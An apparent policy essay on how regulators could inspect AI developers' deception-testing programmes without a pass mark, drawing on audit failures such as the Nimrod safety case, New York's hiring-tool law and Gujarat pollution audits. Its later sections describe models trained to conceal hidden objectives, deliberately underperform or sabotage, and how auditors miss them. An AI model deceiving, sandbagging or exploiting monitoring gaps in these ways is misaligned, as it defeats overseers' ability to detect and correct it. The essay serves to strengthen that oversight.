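OpenAI has built some of this into its systems. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian report, describes a central service that must give permission before a model can produce any output. Staff can use it to stop a task within 35 seconds, and if the service breaks down, the models it controls stop too. Any task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification. An inspector could check fairly easily whether every task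 had one, but not whether the justifications were good.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and decides for itself when its evidence is sufficient. The federal practices also leave that decision to the developer, advising it to resume a run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. The draft duty would also leave the decision to developers, but it would make the steps before it compulsory. OpenAI may not object to this in principle, since its head of global affairs wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company wanted mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026).

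After the failed stop in September, OpenAI said it would resume training its most capable models only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. It resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the incident, with the models cut off from the internet. Under the draft duty, it could still have resumed that day, but only after recording why it was confident and what evidence suggested otherwise.

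## How such duties turn into paperwork and how to tell

A developer could write its reasons for resuming a training run before it decides, and change its mind while writing, or it could decide first and write the reasons afterwards. The two records might look identical, which makes paper compliance hard to detect when a rule has regulators judge firms largely by what they analyse and document.

Some firms that comply only on paper set out to mislead the regulator, but others believe their own documents or don't know how to write better ones.

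### Auditing the system instead of the danger

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors increasingly check an organisation's system of control instead of the activity it is meant to control. The system is easier to check because it produces documents. An auditor also needs less technical knowledge to confirm that a review took place than to judge whether the reviewers were right.

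British railways had this problem. Train operators had to write safety cases, which came up at the public inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash in London, which killed 31 people. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) quotes a former railway inspector who told the inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened on the ground. They seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. BP's auditors at Texas City also focused on whether management systems existed.

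An auditor could similarly confirm that Calder, the imaginary developer, had run 3,000 tests, kept the transcripts and reviewed its plan every six months. All of this could be true even if the tests were too crude to catch a deceptive model.

### When firms' own procedures become the legal standard

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a slower process in *Working Law* (2016). When a law is vague, firms must decide for themselves what compliance means. They set up procedures, which lawyers and personnel managers recommend to other firms, and judges eventually treat the existence of these procedures as evidence of compliance. Her main case is American employment law. Employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964 with grievance procedures and anti-discrimination policies, and courts increasingly accepted these as signs of fair treatment without looking closely at whether they worked.

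The same could happen with AI safety frameworks. If most developers promise to test for deception only above a certain level of capability, a court might regard that as reasonable practice, even though no legislator chose it. This would do little harm if the common practice were good. The PSM rule relies on industry codes by design, but engineers can check those codes against equipment that fails visibly.

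Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, was more critical of firms in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). American law often treats a company more leniently if it has an internal compliance programme. Since 1991, for example, federal sentencing guidelines have allowed lower fines for convicted companies with effective programmes. Krawiec found little evidence that such programmes reduced misconduct, and argued that courts and regulators struggle to tell a real programme from an imitation. A company therefore has a reason to buy the cheapest programme that earns leniency.

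Her argument matters for any law that rewards developers for testing. Such a law is safer if developers earn legal protection by reporting and fixing a specific problem, because a developer with a sham testing programme would have nothing to report.

### Plans that firms copy or never use

Some firms produce paperwork because they can't do the analysis. Robyn Fairman and Charlotte Yapp's study of small British food businesses, *Enforced Self-Regulation, Prescription, and Conceptions of Compliance within Small Businesses* (2005), found that owners tended to think of compliance as doing what the inspector had asked for, although the law expected them to analyse their own hazards. An owner who sees compliance that way has little reason to write an original analysis when a copied template will satisfy the inspector.

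The largest AI developers can afford specialists, so they are less likely to have this excuse. But deception testing is not yet an established science, and copying a rival's list of scenarios is an easy way to look thorough. If an inspector finds the same 50 scenarios at three companies, the companies may be following good practice or just filling in a template.

Other firms write a reasonable plan and then don't use it. In *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007), Olivier Boiral studied Canadian organisations certified under ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental standard, and found that much of the activity around it was ceremonial and served to show outsiders that the organisation conformed. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that facilities that implemented the standard thoroughly performed better environmentally than those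 that implemented it poorly. Both groups held the same certificate, so a customer or regulator could not tell them apart by the certificate alone.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent review that reported in 2009. His executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. The manufacturer had fitted the pipe in about 1969 and the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, so the danger had existed for at least 17 years.

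The Ministry of Defence had required safety cases for military aircraft since 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work on the safety case for the Nimrod, a team at the ministry finished it, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the review in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books).

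Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot pipe, was both open and unclassified.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the misleading impression that it had completed the task. The ministry's team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of them. The ministry's team later classified H73 as "tolerable". In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct ruptured in another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have prompted a reassessment, but it did not.

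Three organisations could have caught the mistake. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, was supposed to guard against a careless analysis but had never clarified its role.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. This is plausible because the danger was physically visible. Fuel could reach a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a compartment with no fire suppression system. The duty to analyse hazards was therefore sensible, but people carried it out badly.

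In his 2017 speech he went further, saying safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security. The evidence for this is weaker, since without a safety case, perhaps nobody would have examined the pipe at all. But a document declaring the aircraft safe did give officials a reason to stop looking for hazards.

Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short and having the people who fly and maintain the aircraft help write them. Nobody at the Nimrod's home base had contributed to its safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. According to Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement body, the review also led to a new independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority.

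An AI developer that has released four models without a known disaster may also come to think that the fifth is safe anyway. It would have less reason to think so than the Nimrod's engineers did. Nobody overlooks a fatal fire, so thirty years without one was some evidence that the risk was low, but a developer may never learn that its earlier models deceived people. The engineers who work with the model every day and see its odd behaviour first would be the equivalent of the Nimrod's maintenance crews.

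### New York City's testing law without a pass mark

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have certain AI hiring tools tested for bias, but it does not set a result the tools must reach. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

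The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40 per cent divided by 50 per cent, or 0.8. Federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The city's law sets no threshold, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking the law, although it might face a discrimination claim under another law.

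The law is narrower than the draft duty for Calder. It prescribes a calculation and requires disclosure, but employers don't have to analyse how bias might arise or act on what the auditor finds. Still, it shows what can happen when a government makes AI testing compulsory without requiring a particular result.

Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts separately. An employer that used an untested tool every day for a year could therefore owe as much as $546,500. That should have given employers a reason to comply, if they expected the city to enforce the law.

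Employers also had a way to avoid the law. Under the city's final rules, it applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight falls outside the law. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies and doesn't have to tell anyone what it decided.

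### What researchers found

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports the first large check on whether employers were complying. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, 155 students on an undergraduate course at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5 per cent, and notices from 13.

The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used AI in hiring, and others may have decided that their tools fell outside the definition. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had made some employers wary of using such tools. The students could also have missed a few reports, since employers often put them in obscure places. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these explanations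 apart.

This is a serious flaw in a testing duty. Legislators could avoid it by requiring firms that consider themselves exempt to say so and explain why. Under the state AI laws, a developer might run no deception tests because it thinks its model could not yet evade control. If it had to publish that judgement, outsiders could at least challenge it.

The audits that employers did publish often revealed little. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 they could find up to November 2024. In some, the auditor had no real applicants to study and used a random number generator to produce scores. Random scores tend to give similar results for every group, whatever the tool itself would do. An employer could also rely on an audit of data pooled from other companies, with little or none from the employer itself.

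Missing data caused a more widespread problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, giving an impact ratio of 0.9. If it also rejected 50 applicants of unknown sex, all of them women, then it advanced 45 of 150 women and the true ratio is 0.6.

Using this extreme assumption, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the more realistic assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and ethnic groups as the known ones, the figure was 28 per cent, which still left many reassuring results uncertain.

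One auditor stated whether tools had "passed" its standards, and the researchers found no published audit in which it failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, or clients with bad results may have stopped using their tools and had nothing to publish.

Only a few of these problems came from breaking the rules. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city largely let auditors decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Hiring bias has an agreed formula and a familiar benchmark, neither of which exists for deception. A deception-testing law that left as much to auditors would probably produce even less informative reports.

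### How the city enforced the law

In a December 2025 audit, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli concluded that the city's enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one possible violation among 32 companies. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations that the department had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Some of these might have had a good explanation, but the gap is too large for a few borderline cases to explain.

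Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the auditors also criticised how the department handled complaints and how little it looked for violations on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells audits under the law, so it gains if enforcement becomes stricter. Still, the criticism makes sense, because a candidate rejected by a tool that the employer never disclosed is unlikely to complain about it. People deceived by an AI model are similarly unlikely to complain.

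The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. By November 2026 it had a new commissioner, a larger budget and more technical staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools in case the department investigated them. Stricter enforcement will probably lead more employers to publish audits, but it won't make the audits more informative unless the city also changes the rules on what auditors may count as evidence.

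### Red-teaming as theatre

Michael Feffer and colleagues made an early version of this criticism of AI developers in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), where they asked whether red-teaming was a "silver bullet or security theater". They compared public accounts of red-teaming exercises with the research literature and found that organisations differed over why to red-team, what to test, who should do the testing and what should follow from the results. They accepted that companies might do good work in private, but thought that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every risk came close to security theatre.

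The criticism is partly out of date, because developers now publish much more, including failed tests and incident reports. But more detail does not necessarily mean better reasoning. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on whether their models had dangerous capabilities. He found that the companies usually did not explain why their results, which often showed quite capable models, meant the models were safe.

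*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Almost all the frameworks lacked numerical limits on acceptable risk and a systematic way to look for unknown risks.

For deception, the missing search for unknown risks is more worrying than the missing numerical limits, because developers can't assume they already know every form deception takes. Nobody can yet justify a specific numerical limit. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, so a low score doesn't prove paper compliance, and a company could hire a consultant and score 90 per cent without changing how it tests its models.

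### How Anthropic rewrote its pause pledge

A company can also follow its plan until the plan becomes too burdensome, and then change it. In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

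Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The new policy instead relies on published safety goals and risk reports.

Anthropic announced the change openly and gave its reasons, which is better than leaving the pledge in place and quietly breaking it. Its argument is also reasonable, because a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals continue. But every developer can make the same argument. The pledge would matter only when pausing was expensive, and a promise that a company can withdraw at that point gives the public little protection.

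A legal duty to follow a published framework does not solve this problem if the company can rewrite the framework, as it can in California. The draft duty would also let Calder weaken parts of its plan, though not the minimum requirements in the rule. The requirements legislators most want to preserve should therefore be in the rule, where they would also bind competitors.

### Signs of paper compliance

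An outsider can look for signs that a testing programme exists mainly on paper, though each sign can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The list of hazards is the same for every model | Staff copied the last plan | The new model is a minor update, and the team found nothing to add |
| The developer chose its tests after seeing the results | It kept the tests that made the model look good | The model recognised the original tests, so the team had to replace them |
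| No test has ever found deception | The tests are too easy | The team finds and fixes problems before the formal tests |
| Findings have no owner or deadline | Nobody intends to act on them | Staff assign and track them in a separate system |
| Testers have no power to delay a release | Their results don't affect the decision | A safety committee has that power and takes their advice |
| Engineers who use the model daily have never seen the plan | Someone wrote it for the regulator | The company keeps the tests secret so that the model can't learn them |

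Some signs of a token search, such as a clean report, are stronger evidence when they recur. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a token search finds nothing 95 per cent of the time and a thorough one 40 per cent of the time. If an inspector thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a developer's searches are token ones, one clean report should raise that to about 37 per cent, and four in a row, on four different models, to about 89 per cent.

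This calculation treats the four reports as independent. If the developer has found a way to train honest models, even thorough searches will keep finding nothing, and the inspector will suspect the developer unfairly. The inspector should treat a long run of clean reports as a reason to check the tests, not as a violation.

Firms can also learn to avoid showing these signs. Once developers know that inspectors look for owners and deadlines, they can assign both to every finding and still ignore the findings. They can also add one trivial hazard to the list each year. A record of decisions that went against the company's commercial interests, such as testers delaying a release, is harder to fake.

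### When planning for show changes what firms do

A planning duty can change firms' conduct even when they comply reluctantly. For example, most of the Massachusetts facilities surveyed acted on at least part of their toxics plans, though they were not required to. Coglianese and Lazer suggest in *Management-Based Regulation* that managers are more likely to consider rules reasonable, and to follow them, if they wrote the rules themselves.

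In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined US industrial facilities that had committed to policing their own compliance with environmental law. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Those with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through, which is discouraging because they are the ones a regulator most needs to change.

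The people a firm hires to maintain appearances may also change how it works. In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik described a government agency in a post-communist country that adopted a new budgeting system for show and kept making decisions the old way. To keep up appearances, it hired staff trained in the new methods. They believed in the system, and as they gained influence, the agency began to use it. If an AI developer hires skilled testers mainly to satisfy a law, they too may expect managers to act on their results.

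## Inspecting and auditing a testing programme without a pass mark

Even without a score to check, an inspector who visits Calder, the imaginary developer, can find out whether the testing plan fits the hazards, whether staff followed it, whether the testers could have found a problem, and whether anyone acted on the testers' findings.

It is easiest to check whether staff followed the plan. If Calder promised 3,000 runs by testers who could see the model's internal activity, the transcripts will show how many runs took place, and access logs will show whether the testers ever opened the tools for viewing that activity.

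The inspector can judge whether the plan fits the hazards by comparing it with what the model does for customers. If Calder connected its bookkeeping agent to email in March and none of the scenarios involves email, even an inspector who isn't an expert on deception can see that the plan is out of date.

The inspector can check whether findings changed decisions by picking a few and tracing what Calder did about each one. They can also pick a release and check what the people who approved it had read. This may reveal findings that never reached anyone with the power to delay the model.

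These records can't show whether the testers were capable of finding deception. To check that, someone has to give them a model with a known flaw and see whether they find it.

### Approving plans, filing them or reading them later

In Canada, regulators must approve a fish processor's food safety plan before the processor can use it. In the United States, the FDA looks at the plan only when it inspects the processor. *Management-Based Regulation* suggests that the approaches differ because the Canadian agency was better funded. As a middle option, a regulator can require firms to file their plans without requiring approval.

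| Method | What the regulator must do | Main weakness for deception testing |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Judge every plan before the developer can use it, and still inspect afterwards | Approval may look like a guarantee that the tests work |
| Filing | Keep the plans and decide which to read closely | A bad plan may sit unread |
| Later review | Read the plan during an inspection or after an incident | The developer may already have released the model |

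Coglianese and Lazer give four considerations for choosing a method, and most of them favour involving the regulator early in deception testing. Officials can't say in advance what a good plan for such testing contains, and firms have a reason to hide costly findings. Early involvement also lets officials share what they know, and a regulator that had read every developer's plan could at least tell each one what it had left out. The remaining consideration is cost, which is manageable with only a handful of developers.

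Approval of a testing plan could do harm if officials don't know enough to judge it. A developer whose model later deceived people could point to the approval in court, and its staff might stop looking for hazards. Filing with a right to object avoids most of these problems. Calder would send in its plan before testing began, and the regulator would have, say, 30 days to demand additions, but its silence would not count as approval. Filing also gives the plan a date that Calder can't change, so an inspector can tell whether Calder chose its tests after seeing the results.

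How often an inspector should visit depends on what they need to check. Coglianese and Lazer point out that occasional visits are enough to confirm that a plant has installed refrigeration, but not that it keeps its surfaces clean, because staff may clean only when the inspector is there. Similarly, an occasional visit could confirm that Calder's test environment is sealed, but not that a tired tester reports an odd transcript. To check that, an inspector would have to be on site most days or read transcripts chosen at random.

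### Planting flaws to test the testers

In the best-known planted-flaw exercise, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in training would reward, even when this made its answers worse. They then trained it to conceal this objective when asked about it. One of the researchers told VentureBeat (*Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*) that this was a "multi-month, somewhat difficult project".

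Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could only ask it questions. Only the fourth team failed to find the hidden objective. With four teams and one model, skill or luck could explain the difference, but the result is a reason to give auditors more than chat access.

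Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes having AI agents play it instead. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and a system that combined the work of many agents found it in 42 per cent. Another agent found 7 of 10 other planted behaviours, but a person had to read many transcripts to pick them out.

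Testers can also fail by accusing honest models of deception. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed in some tests. The honest models could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After up to 160 person-hours, a second team had classified only one of the five correctly. It had missed one of the underperforming models and accused all three honest ones. With up to 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two of the five correctly, the same score it would have got by accusing all five.

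Retraining was more useful as a remedy. One correct worked example was enough to bring out the full ability of both underperforming models. But retraining sometimes improved honest models too, so a developer could use it to remove underperformance without being able to tell which models had been underperforming deliberately.

Anthropic's pre-release audit did well on an easier task. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits classified all five correctly within two hours, using about 2,100 transcripts from an automated auditor. The automated auditor's summaries exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging obscured the incriminating transcripts it had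 flagged individually. An inspector should therefore ask to see Calder's worst transcripts as well as its summary scores.

### What a clean report is worth

An inspector can use the results of a planted-flaw exercise to estimate how much a clean report should reassure them. Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Calder's model has a serious hidden flaw. Calder's testers found 6 of 10 planted flaws, then reported finding nothing in the real model.

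Out of 100 such models, 20 would have a flaw. The testers would find it in 12 and miss it in 8. They would also report nothing for the 80 sound models, so 8 of the 88 clean reports would be wrong. A clean report therefore lowers the chance that Calder's model has a flaw from 20 per cent to about 9 per cent.

This assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. The table shows what happens if they are not.

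| Share of real flaws the testers would find | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2% |
| 60% | 9% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 0% | 20% |

The best evidence against this assumption comes from Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret political loyalties, in 56 models. For each behaviour, they trained some models on documents that described it and others on conversations that demonstrated it. An automated investigator had ten guesses at each model's planted behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary chat and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool.

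With that tool, the investigator succeeded in 83 to 87 per cent of attempts on the models trained on documents. The overall figure was 58 per cent, so its success rate on the models trained on conversations must have been about 31 per cent. Both groups had the same behaviours, so the gap came from how the researchers had planted them. An inspector would put the chance of a flaw after a clean report at about 4 per cent using the first group's success rate, and about 15 per cent using the second's. Newer investigators may do better than this small model from 2025, but that would not show which group real flaws resemble.

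An auditor's chance of finding a flaw also depends on the kind of flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that an auditing agent found planted racial bias more often than gender bias, and gender bias more often than age bias. When the agent could see only what the models wrote, it did better with models that mentioned the bias in their reasoning, so a model that does not state its reasons would be harder to catch.

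Planted flaws can also be harder to find than real ones. Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to underperform need not reason about doing so, whereas a model that developed the habit by itself might reveal it in its reasoning. But a model with a real flaw might behave well because it recognised the audit, a possibility that Treutlein and colleagues did not test.

Because of this uncertainty, a bad result in a planted-flaw exercise is more informative than a good one. If testers miss nine out of ten simple planted flaws, they are unlikely to find subtle real ones, and the inspector can largely ignore their clean report. A high detection rate shows only that the testers can find flaws like the planted ones.

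Ten flaws are also too few for a precise estimate. Testers who find 6 of 10 might have a true success rate of about 26 to 88 per cent, which would put the chance of a flaw between 3 and 16 per cent. If they found 60 of 100, the chance of a flaw would be between 7 and 11 per cent. Developers could share the cost of building a large collection of flawed models, as long as they kept it away from the testers.

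The collection should include models with no planted flaw, to measure false alarms. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested how often an automated auditor would clear such a model. When instructions forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor cleared it in only 8 per cent of attempts, and usually described an invented goal of keeping users engaged. Under two other sets of instructions, the auditor cleared it about half the time.

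In the example above, testers who wrongly accused half of all sound models would raise 40 false alarms along with their 12 real finds, so at best 23 per cent of their accusations would be right. That is hardly better than the inspector's original guess of 20 per cent, and Calder's managers would soon learn to ignore the accusations.

Testers may also try harder when they know they are in an exercise. Braithwaite's quality manager avoided this by slipping weak drug samples in among the real ones, and Calder could likewise add a flawed model to its testers' ordinary workload. A regulator could enforce the rules, as the referee did in the sandbagging contest, and make sure that nobody told the testers which model was planted.

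### The Gujarat audit experiment

Illinois will let each developer choose and pay its own auditor. Coglianese and Lazer warn that when firms use outside auditors, a regulator has to check both whether the firm complied and, if it didn't, whether the auditor should have noticed. A randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how badly this arrangement can fail and how a regulator can improve it.

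Since 1996 the most polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) sent independent engineers to repeat some of the auditors' measurements. For fine particles, the auditors reported 7 per cent of plants above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59 per cent. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

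The system had rules to keep auditors honest. An auditor could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably took none. An AI regulator could look for the same warning sign, since an auditor that charges less than the cost of proper testing is probably not testing properly.

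The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a new system with four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, which the researchers called "backchecks".
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

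Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from hiring more honest people. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary), and the dirtiest plants improved most.

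Because the researchers assigned plants at random, this evidence is stronger than most on management-based rules. But they introduced the four changes together and can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes support one another. For example, a plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if there were no back-checks, and lenient auditors would still attract more customers if auditors weren't assigned at random.

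Plants probably cut their pollution because they feared the regulator, which imposed its harshest penalties for large breaches. In the year before the experiment, about 10 per cent of plants had their electricity or water cut off at least once as a punishment. An honest audit of a deceptive model might change much less if the developer faced no penalty.

Random assignment and central payment would be fairly easy to copy. A regulator could pay auditors from a levy on developers and assign them at random from a list of qualified auditors. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result, but an auditor that wants the job again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

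### What could replace back-checks

Back-checks are harder to copy because they relied on measuring the same pollution twice. An inspector could rerun a sample of Calder's deception tests from its records. This would catch invented results, but rerunning a bad test would only give the same misleading answer.

Planted flaws are the closest replacement for independent measurement, because whoever plants them knows the right answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which a monitor's employer secretly changes what is being monitored and checks whether the monitor reports it. They didn't need to do this in Gujarat, where pollution already varied and engineers could measure it. Nobody has an independent measurement of deception, so a regulator would have to make the secret change. It could then pay auditors more for finding planted flaws and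 for clearing sound models, much as Gujarat's auditors earned more for accuracy.

A regulator could also send two teams to examine the same model separately. Suppose one team finds eight problems and the other finds six, with four in common. The second team found half of the first team's problems, so its six are probably about half of all the problems, which suggests a total of 12. Between them the teams found 10, which leaves two that both missed. This estimate is too low if some problems are hard for everyone to find, as is likely with deception.

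### Who can inspect developers now

Few governments have both the expertise and the legal power to inspect a testing programme. The UK AI Security Institute has the expertise (its staff made up ten of the 13 researchers behind the sandbagging contest) but not the power. The EU AI Office has the power, and the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models.

The National Academies committee advised regulators to choose rules they have the capacity to enforce. On that advice, a government without specialists should start with duties that ordinary inspectors can check, such as filing plans and keeping transcripts. It could add planted-flaw exercises once it has people who can run them.

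For now, private evaluators do most of the close inspection of AI developers, at the developers' invitation. METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in the year to October 2026. METR and Redwood Research also investigated the Hugging Face attack together, and in October METR was investigating incidents involving Anthropic's models.

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch dangers that arise while a company is using the model internally. Evaluators also learn little this way about how well the company monitors its models and responds to warnings. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's.

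Anthropic has made more progress on this promise. It named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and on 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. METR will publish its conclusions. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, but thezvi argues that these fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

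METR's team at Anthropic has six people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says this is far too few to audit a leading AI company, and contrasts it with the teams of examiners who work inside large banks. He is right that six people can't read everything, and a small team can't show that it has found every problem. But it can find real ones, as two researchers did when they found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks.

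### Whether the evaluators are independent

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. But it pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The Gujarat results support this concern but don't show that Accenture would be lenient. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profit groups that would use their own money.

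Evaluators also need to be free to publish unfavourable findings. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over whole reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

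Anthropic has some reason to be careful with firms it doesn't know, since a report could reveal trade secrets or help attackers. But a new evaluator hoping for more work is also the most likely to soften its conclusions. A law could let developers remove specific secrets while giving evaluators the right to publish their overall judgement and a list of what they could not check.

The companies and evaluators have also discussed having employees watch embedded teams. This might protect secrets, but staff would probably speak less freely with a colleague listening. Another idea was to bar evaluators from working at rival companies at the same time. With so few qualified evaluators, that could leave some developers without one.

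Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even good access achieves little if managers ignore the findings. Both companies' schemes are voluntary, whereas the draft duty would require Calder to investigate when an evaluator reports suspected deception.

### Evidence that doesn't come from the firm's documents

Employees can tell an inspector about tests missing from the records. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had fired three employees who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

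Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but the dispute alone could discourage other employees from speaking up. Legal protection should therefore cover conversations with authorised evaluators as well as formal complaints to officials. A whistleblower can be mistaken or have a grudge, so an inspector should treat a complaint as a lead and ask for the transcripts it mentions. Whistleblowers also can't report deception that nobody noticed.

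Incidents can expose deception that both testers and employees missed. METR proposes investigating them by reading transcripts, interviewing staff and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. An inspector could also take Calder's testing plan as it stood the day before an incident and ask whether any test in it would have revealed the problem. If none would have, the inspector should consider whether Calder had any reason to foresee it, because even a careful team will miss some things.

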